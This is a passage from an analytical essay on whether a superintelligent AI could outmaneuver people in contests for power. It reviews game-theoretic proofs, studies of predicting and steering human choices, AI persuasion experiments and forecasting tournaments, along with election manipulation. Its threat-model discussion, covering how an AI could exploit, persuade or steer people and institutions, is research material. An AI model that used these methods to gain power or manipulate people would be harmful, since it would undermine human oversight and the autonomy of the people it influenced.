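At decision 6, player 2 does better by stopping. Player 1 should therefore stop at decision 5, player 2 at decision 4, and so on back to the start, where player 1 stops and the players get 2 and 1. People in experiments usually continue for a while and earn more. The proof then has three steps:

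1. A machine that followed the backward reasoning would earn less than people do, so it would not be superhuman. The same is true if it stopped at its first opportunity more than 75 percent of the time when moving first.
2. The machine must therefore continue often enough for the human to take advantage of it. If the machine plans to stop at decision 5, for example, the human stops at decision 4 and gets 6 while the machine gets 3.
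3. The human earns more in both roles, so the machine is not superhuman.

The first step contains an error. Ismail cites experiments in which play stopped on average at least 40 percent of the way through, and concludes that people earn more than 0.8*m* − 0.5 on average in a game with *m* decisions. But stopping at decision *j* gives the two players an average of *j* + 0.5, so the figure should be 0.4*m* + 0.5. For six decisions, that is 2.9 instead of 4.3. With the corrected figure, the 75 percent argument works only for games with more than ten decisions.

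The second step fails if the machine randomizes. Suppose it always continues at its first decision and stops with probability 0.6 at each of its other two. When the machine moves first, the human's best response is to wait until decision 6 and then stop. Play ends at decision 3 with probability 0.6, at decision 5 with probability 0.24, and at decision 6 with probability 0.16. The human averages 4.28, and the machine averages

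0.6 × 4 + 0.24 × 6 + 0.16 × 5 = 4.64.

When the human moves first, the human does best by never stopping. The human again averages 4.28, while the machine averages 6.64. The machine therefore earns more in both roles against a human who knows its strategy and responds perfectly. The proof also fails for longer games, because if the machine always continues until its last two decisions and then randomizes in the same way, both players' payoffs rise by the same amount.

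Both the 2022 and 2023 versions contain this gap. The 2024 journal version of *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* states the same result with four similar assumptions. The example shows that the centipede game is not a counterexample to superhuman AI, but it doesn't prove the theorem false, since some other game might still be one.

The assumptions also conflict with the objection the theorem is meant to support. The machine has only finite computing power, while the human must find an exact best response in every game, however large, which no reasoner could do under premise 2. The human's unpredictability also adds little. In the example, the human has only one best response in each role, so a machine that knows the human is rational can work out what the human will do.

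Even a valid proof would not rule out strategic dominance. A machine fails Ismail's definition if it earns less than the human in even one game, although it may still do very well in that game. If a machine gets 5 in the centipede game and the human gets 8, both do better than if they had stopped at the start. Governments and firms can win contests for power without earning more than every trading partner.

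Ismail also claims that any three of the four assumptions are consistent, but he gives no example of a machine that is superhuman when one of the assumptions about the human fails.

Ismail recommends restricting AI systems' access to data about people and giving selected researchers access to the systems' strategies. Seeing the strategies would help researchers look for weaknesses like the one in KataGo. But a human who knows the machine's strategy and responds to it is in the follower's position in a commitment game. In the centipede example, the machine earns more because the human knows and believes the probabilities. Letting people inspect an AI system's strategy could therefore give the system the credible commitment it would otherwise lack.

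## How predictable people are in strategic situations

Even the most capable predictor can't exploit a matching pennies player who chooses by tossing a fair coin every round. People usually have to choose without a coin, and premise 3 of the objection is that they are still very hard to predict.

A forecast of someone's choice can fail because the forecaster missed a pattern that a better model would find, because the choice contains noise that no model could anticipate from the same information, or because the person learns about the forecast and does something else. Better modelling would help a superintelligence only with missed patterns. It would have to learn more about the person to reduce the noise, and keep its forecasts secret to avoid a reaction.

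### How well people randomize

Participants in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* threw rock too often against a computer that mixed the three options equally. Other studies disagree about the preference for rock, according to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*. Researchers have more often looked for links between consecutive throws, such as repeating a throw after a win and changing it after a loss.

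*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built to exploit such patterns. The program runs five or ten predictors at once. One predicts the next throw from the player's last throw, another from the last two, and so on. In each round the program follows whichever predictor has done best recently. Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds against it for money, and Wang and colleagues report that it beat more than 95 percent of them.

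Against the 11 students who faced the ten-predictor version, the program won an average of 36 more rounds than it lost. Luck typically shifts that difference by about 14 in a 300-round match, so some of the individual wins may have been luck, but the average is far too large to be chance. One student, who faced the five-predictor version, lost 198 rounds and won 47. The students' slight preference for rock explains only a small part of the program's advantage. On average they threw rock 107 times, paper 96 times and scissors 97 times, so a program that always threw paper would have finished only about 10 rounds ahead.

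The students knew that they were playing a program, so this knowledge alone did not make them unpredictable.

Much simpler machines could already do this in the 1950s. At Bell Labs, David Hagelbarger built one that played matching pennies against people and won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53 percent). His colleague Claude Shannon built a smaller machine that distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45.

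These margins are small partly because people's choices contain a lot of noise. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, asked people online to make up strings of eight coin flips and told them they would be paid only if a computer could not easily tell the strings from real ones. The final data contained 21,975 strings from 471 people. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50 percent chance produces an average squared error of 0.25. Basing the prediction on how often heads followed each of the 128 possible seven-flip openings reduces the error only to 0.2441.

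That reduction of 0.0059 means the frequencies typically differ from one half by about 8 percentage points, so an opponent who always bet on the more likely side would be right at most 58 percent of the time. This figure may understate how predictable people are, because Fudenberg and colleagues removed participants who kept repeating the same string. Even at 58 percent, the opponent would win 5,800 of 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, compared with at most about 5,059 on average against a learner that uses Hedge.

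Professional athletes randomize better in their own sports. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders published a study of ten tennis matches between top players. Servers won about as often when they served to the receiver's left as to the right, as they would in equilibrium, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 professional penalty kicks and found that success rates were about equal on both sides and that players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones.

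Skill at playing close to equilibrium in one game may not carry over to others. An earlier experiment had found that Spanish soccer professionals stayed close to equilibrium in unfamiliar games, but when Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley gave such games to professional soccer, poker and bridge players in a laboratory in 2010, the players did not. A cabinet in its first currency crisis is probably more like an athlete playing an unfamiliar game than one taking a penalty kick.

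### Predicting a first move

Most political and commercial contests don't repeat hundreds of times, so a predictor often has to anticipate what people will do in a situation they have never met. Economists have two main ideas about this. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to an imagined level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In *quantal response* models, people choose better actions more often but not always. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, combine the two. A player with actions A and B chooses A with probability

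1 / (1 + e^(−η × (expected payoff of A − expected payoff of B))),

where the expected payoffs depend on what the player thinks the opponent will do. A larger η means less noise.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested three versions of matching pennies in 2001 that differed only in the payoff *X*:

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses top** | *X*, 40 | 40, 80 |
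| **Row player chooses bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time whatever *X* is, because the row player's probabilities must leave the column player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs don't depend on *X*. A level-1 row player expects left and right equally often. With *X* = 44, top then averages 42 and bottom 60. If η is 0.1, a value that suits these games, the formula gives top a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.8), or 14 percent. With *X* = 320, top averages 180 and bottom 60, and the probability of top is almost 100 percent.

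| *X* | Top in equilibrium | Top predicted for level 1 | Top observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | over 99% | 96% |
| 44 | 50% | 14% | 8% |

Most column players predicted this, even though their opponents were strangers and perfectly rational players would have been impossible to predict in this game. When *X* was 320, 84 percent of column players chose "right", the best response to "top".

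### How much of the pattern a model captures

A model that is wrong 40 percent of the time may be poor, or it may be as good as any model could be. To tell the difference, Fudenberg and colleagues define a model's *completeness* as

(error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

A forecaster who knows how often people make each choice in each situation has the lowest achievable error. A model with 100 percent completeness therefore captures every pattern in the available information, but its predictions may still often be wrong.

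One test used people's first attempts at games with three actions per player. In 359 games in which no action was always worse than another, random guessing was wrong about 66 percent of the time. A model that mixes players of different levels was wrong 49 percent of the time, and predicting the most common choice in each game was wrong 41 percent of the time. The model's completeness was therefore (66 − 49) / (66 − 41), or 68 percent. In 175 games where the level-1 action was much better than the others against a random opponent, the model was wrong 28 percent of the time and the best possible forecast 27 percent, for a completeness of 97 percent. For the made-up coin flips, the best theory reached only 14 percent.

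The lowest achievable error depends on what information the forecaster has. In another test, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted how much money people would accept instead of a lottery ticket. When they sorted people into three groups by their answers about five other lotteries, the lowest achievable squared error fell from about 66 to 55, although the two figures come from somewhat different samples. Some of the apparent noise therefore comes from not knowing enough about the individual, and a superintelligence with access to someone's emails or past decisions could remove more of it.

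High completeness does not guarantee good predictions in new situations. Machine-learning algorithms generally achieve it because they are flexible enough to fit almost any data (*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). Researchers therefore also measure a model's *restrictiveness* by testing how closely it can fit artificial data (*Theory as data compression*, 2026). A model that fits artificial data badly is restrictive, so its success with real data is more informative. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that gives a theory a lower score if many of its possible settings predict badly.

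### Ninety thousand choices

Zhu and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents and learned none of the results until the end. The models predicted the share of people who would choose each action in games left out of their training data. The typical errors below are square roots of the reported average squared errors.

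| Model | Typical error, percentage points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict an even split | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 24% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
| Level-k model adjusted to each game by neural networks | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 9 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium has a larger error than an even split but still gets a positive score, because Zhu and colleagues scored it only on how much of the variation between games it explained, while they averaged two measures for the other models. They set 100 percent at the performance of their own neural network, so a better model could in principle score higher, but there is little room for improvement. Each game had only about 39 players, so even a forecast of the true shares would typically miss the observed shares by about 7 points.

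The networks improved on the simpler model mainly by learning which games people find difficult. In those games, people took longer to decide, and their choices depended less on which action had the higher payoff. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, the adjusted level-k model did just as well without retraining.

These forecasts are of the share of a group that chooses each action, and the spread of those shares implies that even someone who knew them all exactly could guess an individual's choice correctly at most about 80 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues also left out all games with no equilibrium in fixed actions, such as matching pennies, where players benefit from being unpredictable. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that people's strategic choices are inherently unpredictable, but they don't show how well the same method would work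 against someone trying to avoid prediction.

The difficult games in this data are the ones most like real contests for power. If people's choices become noisier as games get harder, ministers and executives may be less predictable in a crisis than these participants were. Some of that noise would be mistakes, which an opponent can exploit without having predicted them.

### Simulating particular people

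Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced a more general model, Centaur, in 2025. They further trained a language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did in almost every experiment.

Critics doubt that Centaur reproduces how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or replaced the instructions for some of the tasks and found that Centaur still predicted the original choices better than it should have if it relied on the instructions. It may have learned patterns in the recorded answers that could disappear when an opponent changes the situation. For predicting opponents, this doubt about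 new situations matters more than the memory result, because a predictor doesn't have to think like a person.

Predicting one particular person is harder. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. They did worse in economic games, which are closer to strategic contests, where the correlation between simulated and real behaviour was 0.66 after adjusting for people's own inconsistency.

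Predictions were poor in a larger set of tests. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to about 500 questions, then compared the twins' responses with those of the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people. Both projects used language models that are now well behind the best, so neither sets an upper limit on how well people can be predicted.

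### Steering choices with a model of the chooser

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could use a model of people to steer them. They trained a small neural network to imitate people doing a simple task, trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network, and then tried the adversary on new people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and an adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but its goal was to get people to choose one of them, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that might be expected from equal rewards. The adversary rewarded the target when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards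 when people were unlikely to choose that square.

This steering depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained on a model that imitated people got that model to choose the target 76 percent of the time, while an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got the same model to choose it only 58 percent of the time.

An adversary that couldn't see how people were doing still increased their errors somewhat. In a second task, people had to press a key at most signals but hold back at rare ones, and this adversary chose when the rare signals came. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random.

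The third task was a ten-round investment game in which the adversary received three times what a person invested and decided how much to repay. One version of the adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, played 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments later and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained to divide the earnings fairly.

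Participants in all three tasks had few options and little to gain or lose. The adversary also controlled every reward or signal they saw, and few governments or firms have that much control over a rival. The experiments predate today's language models. They are better evidence that an adversary can steer people's choices than of how strongly it can do so.

### Persuading people without predicting them

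Influence doesn't always require a detailed model of the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows how much their agreement shifted compared with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

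| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight more hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

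The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

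The systems used the same general strategy with everyone, which was to supply information, although they could respond to what each person wrote. This counts against premise 1 of the objection, that outmaneuvering people requires either optimal play or accurate prediction. A campaign that shifts average opinion by several points can win a close vote even if nobody can predict which voters it will convince.

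In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and conversations with professional canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months after the donation study, neither group's effect on giving was detectable. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but these studies did not test this.

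The participants had also agreed to take part and were chatting in writing with strangers. They had little reason to resist and heard from only one side. In an election, both sides could use AI, which might cancel much of the advantage, and a platform or government could limit an AI's access to voters. A minister negotiating with a rival has advisers, time to check claims and good reason to distrust the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test persuasion on anyone in that position, and they note that experienced negotiators or politicians might also persuade better than the people they recruited.

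## Forecasting and outmaneuvering institutions

The people in those experiments made their choices within minutes. Contests for control of a government or a market can last for years and involve thousands of people, and premise 3 of the objection looks most plausible there. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that superior intelligence loses much of its value over such long horizons.

### Where forecasting skill stops helping

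Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. A sophisticated method is much more accurate than a simple one at short range, but Barak and Edelman expect both to end up no better than a rule of thumb, such as assuming the long-run average, and beyond that point extra intelligence doesn't help. They therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and a much smaller one in choosing a company's strategy for the next decade.

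They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI systems working as their engineers and analysts, rather than with unaided people as is usual, because an AI system pursuing long-term plans would compete with people who have that help. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and an AI staff competing against a firm run entirely by AI. If the all-AI firm gains little from planning years ahead, the two should be about evenly matched.

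Long-term planning may also be hard to train. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task learns little if most of its attempts fail along the way. If each step has a 1 percent chance of ruining the attempt, 37 percent of attempts survive 100 steps, but fewer than 1 percent survive 500. This obstacle affects one method of training and does not set a general limit on what an intelligence could do.

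Their main comparison is with weather forecasting. They reproduce a chart from a Quora answer in which accuracy improves greatly over the years but still falls sharply with each day further ahead. Better sources support this. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The atmosphere's chaos makes forecasts random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Decades of research and enormous growth in computing power have therefore extended the useful range of forecasts by a few days.

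This supports the general argument, but we can't infer the limit for politics from the limit for weather. Some evidence comes from *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so skill still helped at ten months. Philip Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts did little better than chance at around five years. If that pattern holds, skill stops improving political forecasts somewhere between one and five years ahead, which is long enough to cover most election campaigns and takeover battles.

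A strategist can also influence events, unlike a weather forecaster. A company that plans to buy a rival next year can forecast the purchase better than any outsider.

The second piece of evidence is a table of cognitive scores that Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests for men. Some of its rows are:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
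|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. The table could not have shown this even if it were true, because the army's scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If every man in a profession had the top score, the profession would still average only two standard deviations above the mean.

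The table also compares people selected in different ways, since medical schools select on grades while voters and company boards mostly do not. Among chief executives, scores rise with firm size. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found a similar pattern in 2018 using data on more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability and in the top 5 percent on a combined measure that included personality and height.

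These data show that people can reach powerful positions without exceptional test scores, so other things must matter too, perhaps including trust and contacts that a superintelligence would have to acquire. They don't show whether leaders with higher scores get better results. They also cover only humans, and a superintelligence would by definition fall far outside the human range.

### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

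In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stronger claim that people in many fields already perform close to the best level possible, because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, in two of these fields: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

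A short calculation shows what a limit set by chance means. If an event has probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the average squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Nobody with the same information can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 30 percent chance. A forecaster who says 40 percent has an average squared error of 0.22, only 0.01 above that minimum. But if that forecaster pays 40 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the event happens, the average loss is 10 cents, a quarter of the stake. A better forecaster can therefore still profit from one whose average error is close to the limit.

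Metaculus, a forecasting website, has tested the first prediction by having teams of professional forecasters and AI programs ("bots") answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best bots against the professionals:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
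| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For yes-or-no questions, the score is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The score also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

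AI did slightly better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. A bot came third in spring 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company that built it. In September, bots took first, second and fifth place. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It also points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the questions cover only the next four months.

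A third comparison is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The superforecasters' answers dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

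It also suspects that AI systems copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with those prices. Of the entrants with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat the price either. Equal scores for AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may therefore show only that both came close to the market.

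*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. The tournament results don't establish this for forecasting. They show bots catching up with the best human forecasters, and the prediction was that AI would not meaningfully overtake them. If chance sets the limit on accuracy, the bots' scores should level off near where they are now. The scores changed too little between spring and summer 2026 to show whether this has started. The experiments on persuasion don't settle the persuasion prediction either, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't count giving a small bonus to charity as acting against one's interests in the relevant sense.

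Equal accuracy could still give a strategic advantage if one side can make many more forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A system that can afford thousands of forecasts can look for the few opportunities its rivals have missed. But people can buy these forecasts too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people whose accuracy rose by 24 to 28 percent when they had an AI assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old. This supports Barak and Edelman's point that the relevant rival is a human with AI tools.

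### Planning without a long forecast

A strategist rarely has to foresee distant events, because it can change its plan as they happen. Suppose a current pushes a ship a kilometre to the left or right each day at random. After 100 days with no correction, the ship will typically be about 10 kilometres off course. A navigator who checks the position every morning and steers back on course will be about a kilometre off, without predicting the current.

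Replanning works if mistakes do little damage and show up quickly. It doesn't help much with a decision to invade a country or sign a thirty-year contract. People can also replan, so the advantage goes to whichever side notices changes and reacts to them faster. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person must approve every AI decision, usually either the person starts approving them without really checking, or a less cautious competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which let the system act quickly and bring in people when something looks wrong.

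Chess gives some reason to doubt that people add much to a fast and capable system. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs could beat programs alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, presumably because the people would no longer help. They argue that elaborate plans are less useful in business and politics because these are less predictable than chess. But this is an argument against long plans, which a system that mostly reacts quickly doesn't need.

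They also accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, marketing and software engineering. A system that kept winning short contests in these fields could accumulate money and access without a ten-year plan. They answer that defenders would have equally good tools. They suggest that developers could extract useful short-term components from long-term systems, and they note that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. The defence therefore depends on people having AI tools that are about as capable as the rival AI and that they can trust or check.

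Replanning still requires forecasting the effects of one's own actions, and AI systems are less proven at this. A forecaster may judge correctly that a government will probably fall this year without knowing whether a particular leak would bring it down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary ones. Researchers can't rerun history to check such answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using a computer strategy game where it can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

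### Computational hardness as protection for elections

An institution might also be safe because manipulating it requires solving a problem nobody can solve. Theorists have studied this possibility most closely for voting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every ranking-based voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a voter for lying about their preferences, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator.

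The Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates, is easy to manipulate. With four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If one of the first two voters instead submits A, C, D, B, B drops to 5 points and A wins with 6.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked in 1989 how hard it is to find such a ballot. With 20 candidates there are about 2 × 10^18 possible rankings, but a simple procedure avoids trying them all. The voter puts the preferred candidate first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who can take it without tying or beating the preferred one. In the example, B can't go second, because B would beat A with 7 points, so C goes there. B can't go third either, because B would tie with A, so D goes there. Bartholdi,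 Tovey and Trick proved that this procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under the Borda count and several other common rules.

They also found a voting rule that is hard to manipulate. Each candidate's score is the number of rivals they would beat head to head, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Working out the winner is easy, but deciding whether a single voter can make a given candidate win is NP-complete, even if that voter knows every other ballot. They suggested that this difficulty could protect an election. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses for its parliamentary elections.

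These are worst-case results, but protection against manipulation has to work in most elections. Conitzer and Sandholm gave reasons in 2006 to doubt that any reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate. In many elections that a group of voters can influence at all, the group can choose only between the two leading candidates, and those two are easy to find. The group picks any set of ballots for its members and calculates who would win. It then tries the other candidates one at a time, with every member ranking that candidate first and the earlier winner last, until the winner changes. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 20 calculations of the result. The method needs one mild condition, that if ranking a candidate first and the earlier winner last doesn't defeat the earlier winner, no other ballots from the group could make that candidate win.

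Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan took another approach in 2008 and asked how often random lying succeeds. For elections with three candidates, under any rule that treats the candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship, they proved that the chance falls no faster than 1 divided by the number of voters. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz extended this to any number of candidates and to rules that don't treat them alike. Their theorem has three parts:

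1. Take any rule that chooses a winner from *n* voters' rankings of *k* candidates, where *k* is at least 3. Some rules never reward lying. Under one kind, the winner is always a particular voter's favourite from a fixed list. Under the other kind, at most two candidates can ever win, and ranking one of them higher never hurts that candidate.
2. Let ε be the smallest share of all possible sets of ballots on which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into one of these.
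3. If every voter's ranking is an independent random draw, with all orders equally likely, the probability that at least one voter could get a better result by lying is at least 1 divided by some fixed polynomial in *n*, *k* and 1/ε.

The theorem rules out any reasonable voting rule under which chances to manipulate become exponentially rare as the electorate grows, but the probability it guarantees can be very small. In an earlier version for rules that treat the candidates alike, Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Mossel showed that the probability is at least ε² / (10⁴ *n*³ *k*³⁰). For *n* = 100 voters, *k* = 4 candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about 1 in 10^30.

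Experiments are a better guide than worst-case proofs to how hard an election is to manipulate in practice. In 2010 Toby Walsh studied the single transferable vote using random ballots and ballots from real elections. In almost every case, a computer could quickly find a successful manipulation by one voter or prove that none existed, even though the problem is NP-hard.

Size protects large elections from manipulation more than computational hardness does. If a million people vote at random, the margin between two candidates is typically around a thousand votes. Lirong Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that, under many common rules and random voting, a group much smaller than the square root of the electorate can rarely change the result, while a group much larger than the square root almost always can. Real margins are usually far wider than random voting would produce. Secret ballots also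 help, because a manipulator has to rely on polls to predict how others will vote. A superintelligence trying to win a national election would therefore gain more by changing what people want than by calculating false rankings for them to submit.

Committees are easier to outmaneuver. Suppose three members rank three proposals as A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third, the last proposal to enter always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the result. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a policy has several dimensions, such as taxes and spending, and members vote for the option they prefer at each step, an agenda-setter can usually lead them to almost any outcome through a series of majority votes. The members can resist by voting strategically or refusing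 to let one person control the agenda.

### When hardness helps the better-informed side

In voting, the other ballots determine the problem a manipulator has to solve, and most of those problems are easy. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge, studies a case where the better-informed party designs the problem. Barak later wrote with Edelman about AI and long-term planning.

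A seller packages loans into derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on how the loans perform. The seller knows which groups of loans are bad, but the buyers don't. Economists had argued that packaging reduces this problem, because mixing many loans makes the seller's private knowledge about any one of them less important.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups of loans, 30 of them bad. The bad ones always fail, and each of the others fails half the time. The seller creates 1,000 derivatives, each based on 100 groups, and a derivative pays nothing if more than 61 of its groups fail. If the seller spreads the groups at random, a typical derivative contains 3 bad ones and has about a 2 percent chance of paying nothing. But the seller can secretly choose 30 derivatives and put 12 bad groups in each. Each of those 30 then has about a 12 percent chance of paying nothing, while buyers still pay a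 price based on a 2 percent risk.

The buyers can see which groups each derivative contains. To detect the cheating, they would have to find a set of derivatives that share unusually many of the same groups, which computer scientists call the *planted dense subgraph* problem. There are about 10^57 possible sets of 30 groups, and mixing 1,000 groups at random creates many coincidental overlaps. When the hidden cluster is small enough and overlaps only slightly more than chance would produce, no known efficient method can find it, although an unlimited search could. The seller doesn't need to search because it knows where it put the bad loans.

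Arora and colleagues show that buyers with limited computing power can lose more to the seller's private knowledge than buyers with unlimited power, and that packaging assets into derivatives can increase this loss. Their result assumes, as cryptography does, that the buyers' problem is hard in typical random cases. They do not claim to have found real sellers exploiting this.

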